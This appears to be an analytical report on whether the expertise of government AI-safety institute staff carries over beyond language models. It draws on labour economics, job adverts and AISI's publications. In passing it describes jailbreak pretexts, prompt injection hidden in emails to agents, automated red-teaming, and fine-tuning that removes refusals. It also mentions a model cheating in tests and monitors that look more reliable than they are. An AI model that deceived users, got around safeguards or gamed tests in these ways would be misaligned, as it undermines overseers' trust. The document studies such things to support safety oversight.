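# How much of government AI staff's expertise is specific to language models

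## Government AI institutes and their technical staff

Since 2023 several governments have set up public bodies to examine the most advanced AI systems. Their staff test new systems, often before release, study how they could cause harm, and advise ministers and officials. The main ones are the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom, a centre within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the European Commission's AI Office, which also enforces EU law on AI. Together they employ several hundred people. Nearly all the systems their technical staff have worked on are language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Nobody knows whether the next dangerous system will be a language model. If it isn't, only some of what these staff have learned will still be useful.

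### The institutions

AISI is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its researchers test leading AI systems before and after release, brief policymakers in Britain and allied governments, and look for ways to address the risks they find. AISI says its research covers subjects including cyber attacks, the strength of companies' safeguards, and whether an AI system could copy itself or manipulate people. It has more than 100 technical staff, a budget of £66m a year, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5bn. It also publishes software, including Inspect, a toolkit that outside researchers can use to run their own tests.

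AISI cannot compel companies to do anything. It sees unreleased models because the companies cooperate, and its influence comes largely from its place in government. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) notes that AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and that AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre. The legal position may change. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 ministers were examining stronger legal protections against AI risks.

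HM Treasury promised AISI an additional £120m in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) confirms that the sum was in the Budget. The Treasury did not say what period the money covers, although it did for some other items in the same package. If the £120m is added to the present budget and spread over three years, AISI's annual income would rise by about 60 per cent. Over five years, it would rise by a little more than a third.

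The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is much smaller. Until autumn 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and older documents use that name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists tasks including unclassified tests of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, above all in hacking and in biological and chemical weapons. The centre also assesses foreign systems, including for hidden backdoors, and helps industry write voluntary standards. Slides from NIST (2026) record agreements with three leading AI developers that give the centre's staff access to models before and after release. The centre also chairs a taskforce that brings in specialists from agencies such as the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency.

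The agreements are voluntary, and according to Transformer's article, no AI firm or other part of the federal government is legally required to act on the centre's findings.

Estimates of CAISI's budget vary slightly. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST gives the centre a base of $11m and asks Congress for $16m more, which would pay for 34 new posts. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put the new total at $28m rather than the submission's $27m. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre received $10m in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years, and that a bill before the House would provide $20m a year. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the 2026 figure at about $15m because it includes a share of a loan from a federal technology fund. All of these figures are a fraction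 of AISI's budget, about one-eighth according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

An official headcount for the centre is harder to find. The 93 posts in NIST's submission cover its whole AI programme, not only the centre. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as the centre. IFP estimates that a technical employee at the centre costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so a budget of $11m would support about 31 people and one of $15m about 43. At the cost per post implied by NIST's requested increase, the existing budget would support closer to 23. Two to four dozen people seems a fair estimate, though it could be off if other agencies lend staff.

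The European Commission's AI Office differs from both because it is a regulator. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. According to the Commission's *European AI Office*, the Act empowers the office to evaluate these models, demand information and corrective measures from their providers, and impose sanctions. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports a parliamentary reply in which Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August 2026.

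Virkkunen also said the office now has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Commission's page lists "more than 125" staff. The rest of the office includes lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and several of its six units promote AI rather than regulate it, including one for robotics and one for health and the life sciences. The page doesn't list the office's budget.

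Japan, Canada, Singapore, South Korea and some other countries run smaller institutes of the same general type.

The group in question is small. AISI's 100 or more technical staff, two to four dozen Americans and the technical majority of the EU safety unit add up to roughly 150 to 200 people. The publishers round these figures in different ways, and the total is probably low because two of the figures are given as "more than" a number.

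### The vocabulary

A few technical terms recur in these staff members' work. A language model is an AI system trained mainly to predict text, and it takes instructions and answers in words. Phone keyboards use the same idea on a tiny scale to suggest words. Large models can explain a tax form or write a working program because they have learned from so much text and had further training. The prompt is what the user types in, such as "Shorten this letter to my landlord and keep it polite." A different wording often gets a different answer, so some people are much better at writing prompts than others.

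An agent is an AI system, today nearly always a language model, that carries out a task step by step by opening web pages, running programs or sending messages. For example, an agent can look up train times, pick a train and buy the ticket, while a chatbot on its own can only describe the options. An attacker can hide an instruction in an email, and an agent that reads the email may follow that instruction instead of its user's. Staff at the US centre test how easily such attacks succeed, using a replica they built of a set of office software and filled with thousands of invented user files.

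Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on a few thousand of its discharge letters so that the model drafts new ones in the same style. Fine-tuning can also stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, which is one reason testers need to understand it.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, compared these evaluations to the crash tests in which US officials run cars with dummies into walls, publish the data and set safety standards, but American AI companies choose whether to submit their systems for testing. NIST's evaluations include automated tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and tests of hacking, chemistry and biology that draw on experts from other agencies.

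A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its safeguards should block. For example, a chatbot that refuses to explain how to break into a parked car may explain it to someone who says it is for a crime novel. Ordinary users who try this can violate a company's terms of service, so NIST's agreements with developers waive those terms to let government staff jailbreak the models and probe them for security flaws.

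A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Staff at the US centre have partly automated this work with a program that searches for attacks by a method modelled on evolution, in which successful attempts become the starting point for new ones. They measure how much of this searching it takes to break each model, since a model that breaks sooner is easier to exploit.

### The question and the decisions that depend on it

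Some of these terms are more closely tied to language than others. A prompt, as these staff use the term, is a piece of writing, and so in most cases is a jailbreak. Evaluation and red teaming don't depend on language models and are older than them, since engineers were already testing bridges and armies were attacking their own defences. But institute staff have learned all of these skills together, on the same few dozen models, so it isn't obvious from outside, and perhaps not from inside either, which part of their expertise is general and which is specific to language models.

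No one appears to have measured how much of the technical staff's expertise would still help if dangerous AI turned out to be something other than a language model, such as a program that designs proteins from a numerical specification. Testers would still want to know what such a program can do, who might misuse it and whether its safeguards hold, but they couldn't question it or talk it into anything, so they would need other methods. Any estimate of how well the present staff would manage has to rely on what their skills depend on and what happened to experts in older technologies.

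Specialising in language models has so far been the right choice. The models that have worried governments in 2026 are language models, and so are those the institutes name in their recent work, such as the Chinese models DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 in the American institute's case. This is a good reason to treat the question as academic when planning this year's work, but a weaker one when making decisions whose effects last five or ten years, of which there are at least three.

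Whom a director should hire depends partly on how much expertise in language models carries over to other kinds of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts the US centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector. The salaries in NIST's request are consistent with this, since its technical posts would pay roughly $144,000 to $169,000. With few posts and limited pay, a director has to choose between someone who can break current chatbots from the first day and someone with broader training in statistics, machine learning or biology who will take longer to be useful. Choosing the first has no later disadvantage if most skills carry over, but if they don't, the director may have to fill the same post again when experienced people are scarcest.

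Training raises the same problem for the staff already in place. An institute could have its testers spend part of their time on systems unlike language models, as a kind of insurance, but it has little capacity to spare. NIST expects the centre to publish eight evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027 if it receives the full increase in its budget, and only four if it doesn't. At that rate, a few months of practice on robots or protein models could mean one fewer report on a system that people are using.

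The third decision is for treasuries and legislatures, which have to judge whether they are paying for a service or building an asset. IFP leans towards the asset. It estimates that the US centre needs $84m a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of it, and it proposes hiring engineers early because evaluations, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates". That holds only if the same tests can be used on future systems. But IFP itself expects AI to advance in biology and robotics as well as in hacking, and a written test cannot be used on a robot's control system.

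The institutions could remain useful after their staff's knowledge becomes outdated. Their agreements with companies, computing facilities and, in the EU's case, legal powers do not expire when the technology changes. The EU's powers may become less applicable, though, because the AI Office's strongest powers apply to general-purpose models, and a system that only designs molecules would probably not count as one. Britain's £120m and the American bill pay for some things that would stay useful after such a change and some that would not, and the share of each depends on what makes a skill specific to language models.

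## What makes expertise specific to language models

### General and specific skills

Labour economists have long studied how much of what a worker learns in one job keeps its value in the next. They studied firms and occupations rather than AI, so their definitions apply to government testers better than their figures do.

*Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1964) distinguishes general training, which raises a worker's productivity in many firms, from specific training, which raises it more in the firm that provides the training than elsewhere. A machinist trained in the army, for example, has general training because he can use the skill in a steel or aircraft company. Completely specific training is useful only in the firm that provides it. Becker thought much on-the-job training lay between the extremes. The US military of his day provided both kinds. Well over 90 per cent of the country's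 commercial airline pilots had learned much of their trade in the armed forces, while missile crews learned little that a civilian employer wanted.

Skill in jailbreaking is general by Becker's definition, because any large AI company would pay for it, but it is specific to a kind of technology. Becker observed that the military recruited trainees easily and then lost them because civilian employers paid more for the same skills. A government institute can lose testers to AI companies in the same way, but their skill is still in use somewhere. If the technology changes, the testers may stay while their skill loses its value at every employer at once.

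Lazear (2009), in *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, doubted that many skills are specific in Becker's sense. He proposed that all skills are general and that firms differ only in how much weight they give to each. In an earlier working paper on the theory, Lazear (2003) remarked that economists tend to illustrate firm-specific skills with clichés such as knowing where the restrooms are. His own example is a small Silicon Valley company that sells tax software. Its managers need to know some tax law, economics and Java programming. Many employers want each of these skills, but hardly any want all three in the same proportions.

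With two skills, A and B, Lazear writes a worker's output as

y = λA + (1 − λ)B

where λ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the firm gives to skill A. A worker who moves from a firm with weight λ₁ to one with weight λ₂ loses

(λ₁ − λ₂)(A − B).

The loss from changing jobs depends on how far the weights shift and how uneven the worker's skills are. Suppose a tester scores 10 on work with chatbots and 2 on biology. In a job that weights chatbots at 0.8 and biology at 0.2, her output is 8.4. In a job that weights them at 0.3 and 0.7, it is 4.4, although her skills are the same. A colleague who scores 6 on both produces 6 in either job, which is less than she produces in the first job and more than she produces in the second.

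Lazear's model also implies that workers who are surest of staying in their jobs lose the most if they move, because they have the best reason to specialise. In one set of his simulations, where each firm wanted only one of the two skills, the cost of moving tripled from 0.148 to 0.445 as the worker's chance of staying rose from 30 to 90 per cent. If the analogy holds, testers who are confident that language models will stay dominant are right to specialise in them, and will lose the most if they are wrong.

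Gathmann and Schönberg (2010), in *How general is human capital?*, measured how far apart two jobs are. Their 2008 draft (Gathmann and Schönberg 2008) describes the method in detail. It uses a German survey that asked about 30,000 employees, at each of four dates, which of 19 tasks they did at work. For each of 64 occupations, they calculated the share of workers who did each task. This gives every occupation a row of 19 numbers, and the angle between two rows gives the distance between the occupations. A distance of 0 means the same tasks in the same proportions, and 1 means no tasks in common. The average distance is 0.24. Paper processing and printing are almost identical, at 0.002, and the longest move in the data is from banker to unskilled construction worker.

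Gathmann and Schönberg matched these distances to the job histories of more than 100,000 workers. People mostly moved to jobs close to their old ones, and they lost more in wages when they moved further. By their calculation, a graduate who loses a job after ten years in an occupation gives up at least 12 per cent of their wage if they find similar work and at least 30 per cent if they have to move to a very different occupation. Poletaev and Robinson found a similar pattern in American data. In *Human capital specificity*, they report that displaced workers' wage losses are more closely tied to a change in the mix of skills they use than to a change of industry or occupation.

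This is good evidence that the content of the work matters more than its label. But the measure fits AI testers poorly, partly because the survey uses broad tasks such as teaching, repairing, planning and correcting texts or data. A tester who moved from chatbots to protein-design software would report almost the same tasks as before, so the distance would be near zero, even though she might not understand what the new software produced.

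The measure is also symmetric, which is a deeper problem. It gives the same distance between two jobs in both directions, even though moving in one direction is often harder. For example, a surgeon could do most of a first-aider's job, but not the reverse.

### Retention and coverage

An institute facing a change of technology therefore needs two numbers. Retention is the share of what staff now know that stays useful:

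R = Σ wᵢrᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of the staff's expertise that lies in skill i, and rᵢ is the part of that skill that stays useful. Coverage is the share of what the new systems demand that staff can already do:

C = Σ vⱼhⱼ

In this case vⱼ is the weight of skill j in the new work, and hⱼ is how much of that skill staff already have. Each set of weights adds up to 1.

Expertise has no natural unit, but learning time is probably the most workable one. Measured this way, wᵢ is the share of a capable newcomer's training that skill i would take up, and rᵢ is the part of that training that nobody would have to repeat. Judgement that comes from years of experience is hard to divide this way, so any figure will be rough.

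Suppose a team's expertise is 90 per cent test design and 10 per cent biology. If it has to test a protein-design program, 90 per cent of its test design and all of its biology stay useful, so R = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.91. But in the new work, biology has a weight of 0.7 and test design only 0.3. The team has 90 per cent of the test design it needs and 10 per cent of the biology, so C = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. The team therefore keeps 91 per cent of its expertise but can do only about a third of the new job. A minister who hears only the first figure may see no reason to hire anyone.

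Retention can also be low while coverage is high. Suppose a team has spent 80 per cent of its learning time on jailbreaks that no longer work on any model, and the rest on test design, all of which stays useful. Its retention is 0.2. If the new work is nearly all test design, and the team knows enough to do it, coverage could still be above 0.9.

Lazear's formula is close to coverage because it weights a worker's skills by what the job needs. Retention is more relevant to a treasury asking whether past spending on staff built a lasting asset. A director can raise coverage by hiring or retraining, but has little control over retention once the change has happened.

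### Five features of today's language models

A skill is specific to language models if it loses most of its usefulness when applied to other systems. The reason depends on which features of language models the skill relies on. Testers can currently more or less assume that a model has five such features.

Language models take instructions in words, and prompting and most jailbreaks depend entirely on this. For example, a tester who wants to know whether a model can write malware asks it to write some.

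Language models also learned mainly from human text, so a tester can guess roughly what information a model has, and exam questions written for students make reasonable tests. Tricks that work on people, such as flattery or a false claim of authority, often also work on models, probably because the training text contains many examples of people giving in to them.

A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay fixed after training until the developer releases a new version, so staff can test a model in March and expect their findings to apply in May.

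Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and testers can read these steps to see, for instance, whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it misread the question. This evidence is incomplete because the written steps don't always match the computation that produced the answer.

The last feature is that a few large developers make the most capable language models. This is a fact about the industry rather than the technology, and it is why the US centre could get access to so many of these models through three agreements. Knowing those companies' staff, release schedules and habits is useful to an institute as long as there are only a few such companies.

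### Four ways the technology could change

Skills depend on these assumptions to different degrees, so a single imagined future would be a poor test of them. Each of the four cases below is based on a real system or research programme.

The mildest change is a language model with different internals. Nearly all of today's large models are transformers, a design that relates each word to the words before it. Falcon Mamba, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2024, instead reads text in order and carries forward a compressed summary of what it has read. Users notice little difference. A change in how models reason would trouble testers more. In 2024, researchers at Meta built an experimental model that works through intermediate steps as lists of numbers without turning them into words. In July 2025, Tomek Korbak of AISI and about forty co-authors warned that moving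 to such models could remove the readable reasoning that some safety checks use.

A bigger change would be a powerful system with no text interface. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has founded a company, AMI Labs, to build what he calls world models, which learn how physical surroundings change and predict what an action will do. LeCun told a meeting in Seoul that language models don't reliably grasp physical laws, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). He said that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can, and that no car drives itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive in a few hours.

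LeCun's systems predict an internal representation of a scene, whereas a language model predicts the next word, as Alliancy's *Les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) explains. In June 2025, his former group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a system of this type that learned mostly from video. To direct a robot arm with it, a researcher supplies a picture of the desired result. The system predicts the outcomes of many possible movements and picks the movement whose predicted outcome is closest to the picture. A tester who works by rewording requests would not be able to use that method here, because the request is a picture.

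LeCun has a rival product to sell, and language models have improved greatly while he has been calling them a dead end. He also rejects the idea that AI might threaten humanity's existence, so he can't be cited for the view that a dangerous system will look like his. His work does show that prominent researchers are trying to build powerful AI that isn't based on language.

Specialised scientific models do one technical job, such as predicting a protein's shape or proposing new proteins. In October 2025 Eric Horvitz's team at Microsoft reported in the journal *Science* that freely available protein-design tools could rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that many got past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. The suppliers then updated their software, which caught most but not all of the rewritten sequences. The team did not make the rewritten toxins, so the experiment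 did not test whether they would work.

The fourth case is a continual learner, a system that keeps learning while people use it. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), has started a company called Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it always needs updating. The familiar obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it picks up new ones. Sutton thinks this can be solved, but he and Javed have yet to show it at the scale they want, a network with a trillion parameters.

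DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, may have similar plans. A transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, attributed to its founder Liang Wenfeng, describes continual learning as central to the company's research, but DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026).

An ordinary language model can be a continual learner. *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, an opinion article in Mint, describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which language models wrote their own training notes and used them to update their weights. A small model that had solved none of the test puzzles later solved more than 70 per cent. The writer argues that if products worked like this, a test before release would show only what a model could do on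 the day of the test. A model that had learned from a law firm's daily work might become very good at finding loopholes for criminals. Small models might also become more capable than their size suggests while staying below the thresholds that bring a model to a regulator's attention.

The article's claim that all safety evaluations take place before release is too strong, since AISI and the US centre also test released models. But their results still apply only to one version at one date. If models kept learning on the job, a hospital's copy and a law firm's copy would be different systems after six months, and nobody would have tested either.

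The table shows whether each of the five assumptions holds in each of the four cases. The entries are judgements based on how each kind of system works. "May break" means the answer depends on the design.

| Assumption | Changed internals | No text interface | Specialised scientific model | Continual learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes instructions in words | Holds | Breaks | Breaks | May break |
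| Learned from human text | Holds | Breaks | Breaks | May break |
| Fixed after training | Holds | Holds | Holds | Breaks |
| Reasoning readable as text | May break | Breaks | Breaks | May break |
| Made by a few large developers | Holds | May break | Breaks | May break |

Several of the continual learner's entries are uncertain because the label covers quite different projects. A language model that updates its own weights would still take instructions in words, while an Oak Lab agent that learns from its own experience might never have processed any text. It is also unclear who would count as the developer, since every hospital or law firm would be training its own copy. Systems with no text interface could also have many developers. LeCun advises Project Tapestry, which plans to train a large model on data that stays with the companies and countries that hold it, so many organisations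 would share in making it. Protein models have already spread beyond the big companies because a university group can afford to train a useful one.

The number of broken assumptions is a poor guide to how much expertise an institute would lose, because some assumptions support far more of its work than others. A change to models' internals breaks one assumption at most, but that assumption would matter a great deal to a team whose main job is reading models' written reasoning.

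### What protein models show about architecture

Protein models are a reason to doubt that architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections inside a network, matters most for the staff's skills. People who discuss the next paradigm in AI often mean a new architecture.

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which come in twenty standard kinds. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. A network can learn to predict the next letter just as a language model learns to predict the next word. In 2022, Noelia Ferruz and her colleagues published ProtGPT2, which uses the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, but was trained on about 50 million protein sequences instead of web pages.

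An engineer who can run and fine-tune GPT-2 can do the same with ProtGPT2, a model that generates protein sequences, using much the same software. A jailbreak specialist's skills are almost no use with ProtGPT2, because users can't ask it for a toxin in English and it has no refusals to get around. The user enters the first few letters of a protein sequence, or none, and gets more letters back. Some later protein models accept keywords for the function a user wants, but choosing from a fixed list is more like filling in a search form than holding a conversation.

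The developers of biological models have to put their safeguards elsewhere. Some leave dangerous viruses out of the training data, and an attacker might try to undo that by fine-tuning the model on the missing sequences. A tester who understands fine-tuning could check how well this attack works, but would struggle to interpret the results, because a sequence of three hundred letters might describe a harmless enzyme or a poison. Finding out which requires other software, a biologist and eventually laboratory tests.

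Falcon Mamba is the reverse case. Its architecture differs from that of ordinary chatbots, but a tester still types a request and reads the reply. Particular jailbreaks might need rewording, though the method of finding them would stay the same. A jailbreaking specialist's skills therefore carry over to Falcon Mamba, but not to a model that has a familiar architecture and doesn't use words. At least for the skills that staff use when they talk to a model, expertise is specific to language models because of their interface and training data much more than their architecture.

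Researchers who look inside a network for the parts that produce a given behaviour are an exception. Their tools depend on architecture, so the tools should adapt more easily to ProtGPT2, a transformer trained on protein sequences, than to Falcon Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. The conclusion would be weaker for an institute with many such researchers.

A more practical objection is that users may never deal with the protein model directly. A chatbot can take a request in plain English, run the design software and return a sequence, and testers could attack the chatbot with the skills they already have. But a trained biologist can download many of these tools and run them without a chatbot, while a novice probably needs the help. Prompting and jailbreaking skills would therefore keep some use in testing for misuse by novices, but lose most of it in testing for misuse by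 experts. AISI has already tested protein models, so its staff have some practice with them.

Reports of a powerful system that people don't operate by typing would give an institute director better early warning of a change than reports of a new architecture.

### Specific skills and outdated skills

Progress in language models can also make a skill specific to them useless, even while they remain dominant. In 2022 researchers found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to a question made language models much better at arithmetic. Prompt writers learned the trick, but many current models work through the steps without being told, so the sentence now adds little. Early jailbreaks that told ChatGPT to play a character with no rules also became much less effective, because developers trained their models to resist them.

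Skills that aren't specific to language also go out of date. Many machine-learning engineers spent years mastering TensorFlow, a software library from Google, before much of the research field moved to a rival, PyTorch.

The difference affects how to count losses. Let sᵢ be the fraction of skill i that would still be useful on some future date if language models stayed dominant. If the paradigm changes before then, only a fraction rᵢ of that remains useful, so the change causes a loss of sᵢ(1 − rᵢ). The rest of the loss, 1 − sᵢ, would have happened anyway.

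Perhaps a tenth of the jailbreaks that work on this year's models would still work in three years, and none would work on a protein model, so a file of them has s = 0.1 and r = 0. A change of paradigm then removes a tenth of the file's present value, and ordinary ageing removes the other nine-tenths. For the ability to invent new jailbreaks, s might be 0.8 and r would again be close to 0, so the change removes about 0.8 of its present value. The figures are invented, but they show why a new paradigm would remove much more of the skill's value than of the file's, even though the file looks like the most perishable thing the institute owns. Estimates of retention have to leave out ordinary ageing, or they will overstate the loss from a change of technology.

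## What the institutes hire for and work on

No known survey or study covers these staff members' skills. The institutes publish some figures on staff numbers and pay, but not what their people know or where they learned it, so any weights in the retention formula have to come from indirect evidence. Job adverts show what an institute wants people to know when they start, and published research shows which systems they then work on. The adverts suggest the institutes recruit quite widely, but the research suggests most recruits end up working on language models.

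### Adverts in Brussels and Washington

In July 2026 the EU's AI Office began looking for about 40 contract staff to help enforce the AI Act in 2027. According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the number depends on the budget, and the posts are for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The Commission doesn't say how many posts each group will get.

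The Commission describes ten kinds of candidate for its technology specialist jobs, and two of the descriptions mention topics specific to language models. Machine-learning specialists might know about large language models, and safety specialists might know about jailbreaking and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read). These two descriptions also include skills that have little to do with language, such as computer vision (analyzing images) and data poisoning (corrupting the examples a model learns from). The other eight cover software engineering, social science, computer security, project management, auditing, computer chips, forecasting, and particular dangers such as chemical weapons.

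Two out of ten is a weak measure, though, because the Commission might hire six safety specialists and no chip specialists, and one candidate can match several descriptions. The duties are also narrower than the descriptions. Technology specialists may have to build and run tests of general-purpose AI models, which for now are mostly language models. Someone who joins as an expert on chips will probably spend much of their time on the chips that language models need.

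The US centre's advert for technical staff on CAISI's Frontier Assessment team, which dates from before the centre's change of name, is broader still. Applicants needed a year of experience that showed an understanding of machine learning or software engineering, a record of doing AI research or building software, and some work on technical projects in a team. The advert mentions language models only in the instructions for applying, where candidates had to certify that they did not use one to write their answers.

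Federal hiring rules probably explain some of this. The job falls under a general standard for IT posts, so the centre also has to ask for customer service and attention to detail. A manager who wanted an expert on language models might have had no obvious place to say so. However, the duties include testing how well agents perform in areas relevant to national security, which in practice means testing language models.

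### Eight adverts from AISI

AISI's adverts are more specific. One that closed in September 2026 was for people to join its Misuse Red Team and attack the safeguards of the most advanced models. The first item on AISI's list is hands-on research experience with language models, such as training or evaluating them. Experience of red teaming "any kind of system" comes later, among the extras. Someone who had spent ten years breaking into banks' networks to test their security would have one of the extras but lack the first item. They might still get the job, since AISI says it doesn't expect any one applicant to have everything.

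Seven other AISI adverts from between April and September 2026 give enough detail for a comparison:

- The Model Transparency team, which studies whether testers can still rely on what models show them, wants scientists and engineers. The advert is AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*.
- AISI's *Research Engineer* is for the Societal Impacts team, which works on harms such as crime and damage to mental health.
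- AISI's *Research Assistant* is for a six-month post on the Human Influence team, which runs experiments on how AI changes people's attitudes and behaviour.
- The Chem-Bio team, which deals with chemical and biological weapons, advertised for a senior engineer in an AISI (2026) notice.
- The same team also wants a specialist in biological models, in AISI's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*.
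- AISI's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* is for someone to protect the institute's own computing platform.
- A cyber security researcher would build the simulated networks and puzzles that AISI uses to test how well models can hack.

The table sorts what AISI asks of applicants into the five skills that later sections examine, and a further column shows whether AISI mentions language models. "Main" means the skill is part of AISI's main description of the person it wants, even as one of several options. "Extra" means AISI lists the skill only as an optional strength, and a dash means AISI doesn't ask for it, although it may still be part of the job. Prompting includes studying a model purely through its answers. Threat modelling includes expert knowledge of a field in which people could do harm, such as hacking or biology, because a good threat model requires it. These classifications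 are judgements, and another reader would probably change a few of them.

| Job | Language models named | Prompting and jailbreaking | Evaluations | General machine learning | Threat modelling | Policy judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse Red Team | Main | Main | Main | Main | Extra | – |
| Model Transparency | Main | Main | Main | Main | – | – |
| Chem-Bio senior engineer | Main | – | – | Main | Extra | – |
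| Human Influence assistant | Extra | – | Main | Main | Extra | – |
| Societal Impacts engineer | – | – | Main | Main | Extra | – |
| Biological Models scientist | – | – | Main | Main | Main | Main |
| Cyber security researcher | – | – | Main | – | Main | – |
| Platform security engineer | – | – | – | Extra | Main | – |

AISI makes evaluations a main requirement in six of the eight adverts, and general machine learning in six. Only three make experience with language models a main requirement, and the kind of experience varies. The red team wants research experience, as does the Model Transparency team for its scientists. The Chem-Bio team only wants an engineer who knows the software tools around language models, which a good programmer could probably learn in a few weeks.

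All eight adverts also call for programming, mostly in Python, and the Human Influence team requires statistics and experience of running experiments on people. None of these is among the five skills, which were chosen with AI in mind, but they would keep their value under any of the four changes of technology. The list therefore leaves out some of the most durable things that staff know.

Job adverts rarely list knowledge of models and knowledge of dangers together as main requirements. The Misuse Red Team and the Model Transparency team have the strongest requirements for language-model expertise, and neither requires expertise in hacking or biology. The three adverts that do require such expertise don't mention language models. AISI seems to hire some people because they understand the models and others because they understand how somebody could do harm. If a protein-design program became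 the main worry, nearly all of the biologists' expertise would still apply.

The Biological Models post is the strongest evidence that AISI is already preparing for something other than language models. Candidates must have worked directly with models that design proteins, predict their structure or do similar scientific work. They must also know enough biology to tell whether a test makes scientific sense, and the job includes judging whether a computational result would hold up in a laboratory. The team they would join includes virologists and bacteriologists, and AISI says its research will expand greatly over the next year.

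AISI's advert for its Model Transparency team also bears on the four cases. AISI gives changes in model architecture as one reason models may become harder for testers to oversee, so the team is already thinking about language models with different internals. Its scientists could also use methods that look inside a network, and experience with those is a plus but not a requirement. None of the eight adverts mentions robots or systems that keep learning after release.

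Some of the experience AISI asks for is in using language models, not testing them. Everyone on the Model Transparency team must be able to direct AI agents to do parts of the work and check the results. For the Biological Models scientist, experience using AI tools to speed up research is desirable but not required. This skill would stay useful even if the system under test were a protein model, unless something better replaced language models as assistants.

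Eight adverts are not a representative sample of AISI's staff. Several cover a range of seniority, so one advert may be for several posts, and two of the eight come from the Chem-Bio team. Adverts also describe the people an institute hopes to hire, who may not be the people who accept the salary it offers.

### What staff learn after they arrive

A more serious weakness of adverts as evidence is that they describe people before the job has taught them anything. In May 2026 four AISI experts spent part of a day trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They asked for the ingredients in various ways, and when the chatbot refused, they used their own algorithm. A new hire might already understand such attacks in general, but probably develops a feel for which approach will work on which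 model over many days like that one.

Working on AISI's cyber team can give people expertise far from what they were hired for. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a standing invitation to cyber security experts and software engineers, describes day-to-day work that includes building simulated networks for models to attack, testing unreleased models and investigating cases where a model cheats in a test. (It lists no requirements, so it isn't in the table.) After two years of this work, a hacker who had never studied language models before joining could know more about how they behave under test than most academics do, but a job advert wouldn't show that knowledge.

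AISI expects people to learn at work. It tells applicants for the platform security post that they needn't be career security specialists, because they should learn security on the job, with mentoring and a learning budget. In an older advert for its safeguards team, *Research Scientist/Research Engineer*, AISI asked for knowledge of the architecture and training of frontier models, and also judged candidates on whether they could learn through coaching.

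AISI's 2026 adverts offer staff five days off for learning and development and an annual stipend. If that means five days a year, formal training takes up a little over 2 per cent of the working year, and staff must learn nearly everything else on the job. The expertise they add after joining will therefore be about whatever they test, and adverts understate how specific to language models that expertise becomes.

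This also limits what an institute can infer from having hired broadly. Two machine-learning graduates with the same training could spend three years at AISI, one on jailbreaks and the other on protein models, and have quite different prospects after a change of technology. How much of their expertise stays useful depends on both the general skills they brought and the specific ones they added. The adverts are better evidence of the general skills, and the institutes' published work is better evidence of the specific ones.

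### What AISI publishes

AISI's blog is the fullest public record of what any of these institutes works on. It has 48 posts from 4 December 2025 to 26 October 2026, each with a title and usually a short summary. AISI's list of red-team research adds a 49th, from 23 November, in which AISI warns that one part of a test can make the systems that monitor AI look more reliable than they are. The blog may have carried other posts in November.

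The counts below group posts by the kind of system they cover, judged from titles and summaries. A post counts as about language models if it reports on one, on an agent built on one, or on tools for testing either.

| Subject of the post | Number of posts |
|---|---|
| Language models, or agents built on them | 34 |
| Other kinds of model | 2 |
| No particular kind of model | 13 |

Twelve of the 34 posts name a language model, such as GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3, or use a phrase such as "text-based AI models". The other 22 refer more loosely to frontier models or AI agents, or describe work such as jailbreaking without naming a model. They count as language-model posts because every frontier model AISI names is a language model, but a stricter reader could classify some of them differently.

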